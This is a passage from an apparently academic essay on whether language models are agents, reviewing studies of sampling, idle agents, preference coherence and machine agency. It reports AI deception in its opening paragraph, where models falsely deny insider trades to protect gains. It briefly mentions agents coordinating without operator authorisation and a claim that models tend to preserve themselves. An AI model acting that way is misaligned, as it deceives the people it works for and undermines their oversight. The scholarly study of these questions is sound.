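Shkolnikov applies this to deception. For example, a model might sometimes trade shares on inside information and then be asked to report what it did. If it denies real trades about as often as it reports trades it never made, it is merely unreliable. If it favours the false answer mainly when that protects its gains, the advantage seems to be affecting what it says. In experiments on two families of open models, he found some behaviour that only looked deceptive, but also direct evidence that what the other party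 knew could affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

He adds that even this wouldn't establish agency, because the strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data, as when someone reads out a misleading script. The origin of a strategy is relevant to blame, but requiring that it originate with the agent seems too demanding as a general condition on agency. People learn most of their strategies from others, and a child who copies her brother's way of hiding biscuits is still acting when she hides them.

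### Whether sampling is choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for what they produce. He relies on the idea of *commitment-bearing agency*, the capacity to take one's actions as one's own and to answer for them. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend exercises it, and someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure doesn't. The argument runs:

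1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality (which this account has called original) and the capacity to attribute one's actions to oneself.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action, and so lack this kind of free will.
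5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Nearly all the dispute is about the fourth step. Keshet supports it by describing a model as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with a separate rule for picking each token. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. A rule that always takes the most likely token will produce "yes" every time, and a rule that draws at random will produce "no" 40% of the time. Drawing at random doesn't involve weighing the case for "no". He concludes that random variation isn't choice, and this is surely right, since a loose contact in the bedside lamp's button would also make its response vary without giving it a will.

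But few defenders of machine agency rely on the random draw. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.99 when a user asks it to help poison a neighbour, the interesting question is what produced that probability. Describing the model as an input-output mapping doesn't answer this, because Block's list of conversations and Aunt Bertha could have the same mapping while producing their answers differently. The description also doesn't distinguish models from people, if a person's constitution, past and some chance determine what she does.

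Keshet therefore also needs his claims about meaning and ownership. On meaning he follows Searle, arguing that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, while a thermometer that gives the wrong reading has only malfunctioned. He adds that models learn from the statistics of human text, and that developers use sampling only after training has finished. That is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, in which the training program draws outputs from the model, scores them and changes the weights accordingly. The omission is significant because theories like Dretske's give a good deal of weight to whether a model's own outputs helped to form it.

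His point about ownership is stronger. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. A person who did this could at least be challenged about it the next day.

Keshet replies to four objections:

- Dennett's intentional stance only shows that it is useful to treat a system as if it had beliefs.
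- Functionalists say that the right organisation is enough for a mind, but organisation isn't enough unless the system's states mean something to it.
- Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, still require an agent to respond to reasons, and models follow statistical correlations.
- Models can produce sophisticated moral arguments, but they take no stand on what they produce.

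The second reply mostly restates the fourth premise, since a functionalist thinks that the right organisation makes a state mean something to the system. The third reply assumes that a process can't be both statistical and responsive to reasons. But nerve cells also fire with certain probabilities, and people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Researchers can test whether a model's answers change when the reasons change and stay the same when only irrelevant details change.

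Keshet's argument is about moral responsibility, and someone can act intentionally without being morally responsible. A toddler who hides his father's shoe does it on purpose, but nobody holds him to account in Keshet's sense. So one could accept Keshet's conclusion and still think that a language-model agent sometimes acts intentionally.

### Agents with nothing to do

Critics often say that chatbots only do what somebody asks. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) observed what agents did without a task. He ran six models from four companies three times each, with ten cycles per run. After each cycle, the program started the model again with its full history and a note the model had written for its next cycle. The agents could store and retrieve memories and message a human operator, who replied only when an agent wrote first.

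In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One of OpenAI's o3 agents began with ant colonies and came up with the idea of a chemical trail that would repel ants instead of attracting them. It turned this idea into an algorithm and then a program. It couldn't run the code, so it worked through it in text and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It instead began by rereading its notes on itself, and recorded that the prediction had failed. In the remaining seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

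The model made a large difference. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider had set the randomness of the models' outputs very low, which might explain why runs of the same model resembled one another. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at the lowest setting and was the only model whose runs fell into all three groups.

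The agents started with a vague task. They were told that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. The loop, not the agent, began each cycle, and Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the training data. Still, the runs show that the instructions leave most of the behaviour undetermined. The same few sentences led to ant algorithms in one case and an essay on the Ship of Theseus in another, and the difference came from the models and from what each run had already written. This is a little like the flies in the white cylinder, whose surroundings didn't explain when they turned.

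Some engineers treat starting without a request as another feature to build. In 2026, for example, an agent on somebody's computer received an automatic message that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, with no instructions. Over about fifteen rounds, the agent checked which programs were using the network, wrote three small monitoring tools, read some technology websites and corrected an inconsistency in the names of its own files. Its developers had given it routines for idle periods and forbidden it to publish anything, spend money or make destructive changes.

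Whether a timer counts as an input depends on whether we mean the model or the whole agent program. The timer's message is clearly an input to the model, because it arrived as text like any other. But the timer is part of the program, so the program as a whole received no input from outside, unless the user's absence counts as one. We face the same choice with animals. Signals from an empty stomach are inputs to a dog's brain, but we usually say that the dog is hungry and has gone to look for food, not that it is responding to an input from its stomach.

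There is a good reason to treat the whole dog as one system, since its stomach and brain keep each other going. But we could include the program's timer or leave it out, and neither choice seems more correct. Barandiaran and Almendros had this in mind when they said that a chatbot isn't an individual. I find this the most persuasive part of their case, although it shows only that there is no clear answer to who started the work, not that the program didn't.

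An instruction can also determine very little of what an agent does next. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. So one sentence from a user can start what would be two days' work for a person. The agent does most of that work in response to things it has found or made along the way, so describing it as reacting to a prompt leaves out most of what it responds to. In August 2026, METR also reported on agents that had worked together in ways their operators had not authorised.

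Long tasks are still difficult because even a few errors can ruin them. In Barandiaran and Almendros's example of baking a cake, an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time may still put eggshells in the mixture and the mixture in the fridge. If every step had to succeed, and each did so independently with a probability of 0.98, the chance of completing 34 steps would be about a half. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes has better odds. That is one reason to treat success at long tasks as evidence of goal-directed behaviour, in the sense that a torpedo is goal-directed and perhaps in a richer sense, though it isn't evidence about whose goal it is.

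### Whether models have stable preferences

If a system has aims of its own, they should show up in more than one place. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and then looked for a single scale of values that would explain the choices. In their model, the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

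P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ is the average value that the model seems to give an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick A about 84 per cent of the time. No such scale will fit a model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

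The scale fitted the preferences of larger models better, and these models less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models become more capable. Some of these values were unwelcome, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

Ariba Khan and colleagues gave reasons for doubt in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which mainly studied surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. They found that trivial changes in presentation could greatly shift a model's answers, and that its answers on some topics poorly predicted its answers on others. They also re-examined the result about lives in different countries. Much of the apparent preference disappeared when the model could say it valued the lives equally.

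These findings are compatible, because a model could answer consistently while the format stays the same and differently when it changes. It is harder to say how much instability an agent can have. People's choices also depend on wording. For example, doctors judge an operation more favourably when told that 90 per cent of patients survive than when told that 10 per cent die, yet nobody infers that doctors have no preferences. But a person's preference for staying alive would persist through almost any change in wording, and Khan and colleagues' results raise the question of which of a model's preferences are that stable.

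Both studies also rely on models' answers about hypothetical choices. Bennett's cat showed its desire to get into the kitchen by scratching, climbing and waiting. A comparable test would examine what agents do when several routes lead to the same outcome.

### The case for agency

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that a theory of mind close to Dennett's supports attributing beliefs and desires to ChatGPT, including a desire to be helpful. A user who expects ChatGPT to try to help will usually be right about its answers, whereas one who supposes, as a critic might, that it really only wants to predict the next token could predict almost nothing about them. Whether this predictive success justifies attributing desires to ChatGPT depends on whether one accepts the theory, and Block's list is as much of a problem for that theory as for Dennett's.

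Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question normally involves understanding it, and making a suggestion involves having some idea of the other person's goal. They argue that anyone who accepts these ordinary descriptions should therefore also accept that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject the reply that the system is just predicting tokens, because a brain is in the same sense just passing signals between cells.

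Cappelen and Dever contrast Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, which soon stops seeming like someone who is talking to you, with current models, which continue to seem that way. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply that models can become less accurate over a long conversation, and that an impression doesn't become correct by lasting, since a better imitation would also sustain it for longer. They also point out that grammar encourages the impression, because ChatGPT is already the speaker in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France".

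This is a fair warning about Cappelen and Dever's first step. If "answers questions" means only that suitable text appears after a question, then Block's list answers questions too, and doing so doesn't imply understanding. If it means more, critics won't accept as an observation that a language model answers questions. Cappelen and Dever can say that we don't ask for a theory before accepting that a stranger has answered us, but we already know a great deal about what usually produces a stranger's words.

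In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons. Such training differs importantly from learning to predict existing text, where a language model's guess has no effect on what comes next because the text is already written. When the model learns by carrying out tasks, each step helps determine what it faces next, and training strengthens a step because of what it led to.

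Suppose an agent gets higher scores when it runs its program before handing it in, and so comes to do this regularly. The good results explain why it now runs the program, much as the monarch butterfly's taste explains why Dretske's bird turns away from it. Many language models have been trained this way since about 2024, so Butlin's argument applies to them better than it did to the chatbots of 2022. A follower of Varela will say that the scores belong to the engineers. Butlin's conditions don't require the scores to belong to the agent, and it is hard to see how to settle this disagreement without first deciding what the word "agency" is for.

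In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung suggests replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and how well it can act for reasons. A chess program plans well but affects little beyond the board. Giving a chatbot tools increases its effect on the world without necessarily changing how well it acts for reasons. These profiles help describe differences between systems. But Barandiaran and Almendros would object that no amount of planning makes up for a lack of norms, and we can't tell from a profile whether they are right. Freire and colleagues prefer the term "agentic tool" for something that pursues, with some independence, goals that people set.

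In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026), a functionalist sympathetic to machine agency, considers today's reasoning models "emergent agents" because, in her view, they tend to preserve themselves and respond to reasons to some extent. She thinks they would also need continuity over time and a stable personality to become full agents.

Another experiment by Szeider suggests how far they were from this in 2025. After the ten cycles, he had each of the six models take over every agent's history, including those produced by other models, and rate its own experience from 1 (none at all) to 10 (something like a human being's). Grok 4's ratings averaged 1.0 when the history was its own and 9.3 when it came from Claude Sonnet 4. A model's description of itself seems to have depended heavily on the transcript it was given. That fits Keshet's claim that models don't own what they produce, at least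 for those models.

A stricter condition would require an agent to have a lasting state that its environment doesn't completely determine. This rules out a bare model between conversations, but it is easy to meet. An agent could toss a virtual coin, record the result in a private file and consult it from then on. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives this one bit of autonomy if the file counts as part of the agent, and zero if it counts as part of the environment. The condition therefore needs to specify what the state does, and it has the same boundary problem as the timer.

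### What would change their minds

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish being an agent from behaving *as if* one were, so better performance would not persuade them that language models are agents. They would need to see a system whose organisation lasts only as long as its own activity sustains it, and which adjusts what it does accordingly. A system would at least be a serious candidate if it lost whatever it failed to practise, like the robot whose habits fade unless it acts on them, and sought out occasions to practise.

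It is less clear what would persuade Keshet. His complaint about promises suggests that one kind of evidence would be a system that treated what it had said last month as binding, noticed when it was about to contradict it, and either kept to it or gave a reason for changing its mind. But he also requires a system's states to be meaningful for the system itself. If no behaviour or internal structure could count as evidence of that, a transformer's architecture isn't evidence against it.

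On the other side, Goldstein and Lederman would have reason, on their own theory, to withdraw their claim if attributing beliefs and desires stopped helping anyone predict what the systems do. That could happen if Khan and colleagues' results held for most of what models seem to want. Cappelen and Dever's view would be harder to defend if longer acquaintance with current models had the same effect as it did with Weizenbaum's program.

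There is a test from animal psychology for a view like Butlin's. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, made the food repellent to some of them by pairing it with illness. When those rats could next press the lever, they pressed it less, even though pressing now produced no food and so couldn't have taught them anything new. They seem to have been pressing to get the food. In a similar experiment, rats trained for much longer kept pressing even after the food was made repellent, apparently out of habit.

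An experimenter could train an agent to run a check that leads to some result, then let it discover in an unrelated document that the result is no longer worth having. If the agent dropped the check without further training or being told to, that would be evidence that it ran the check for the sake of the result. If it carried on, Butlin's opponents could reasonably call the check a habit. The test wouldn't settle the question for Barandiaran and Almendros, who would point out that the rats, unlike the agent, had been sick.
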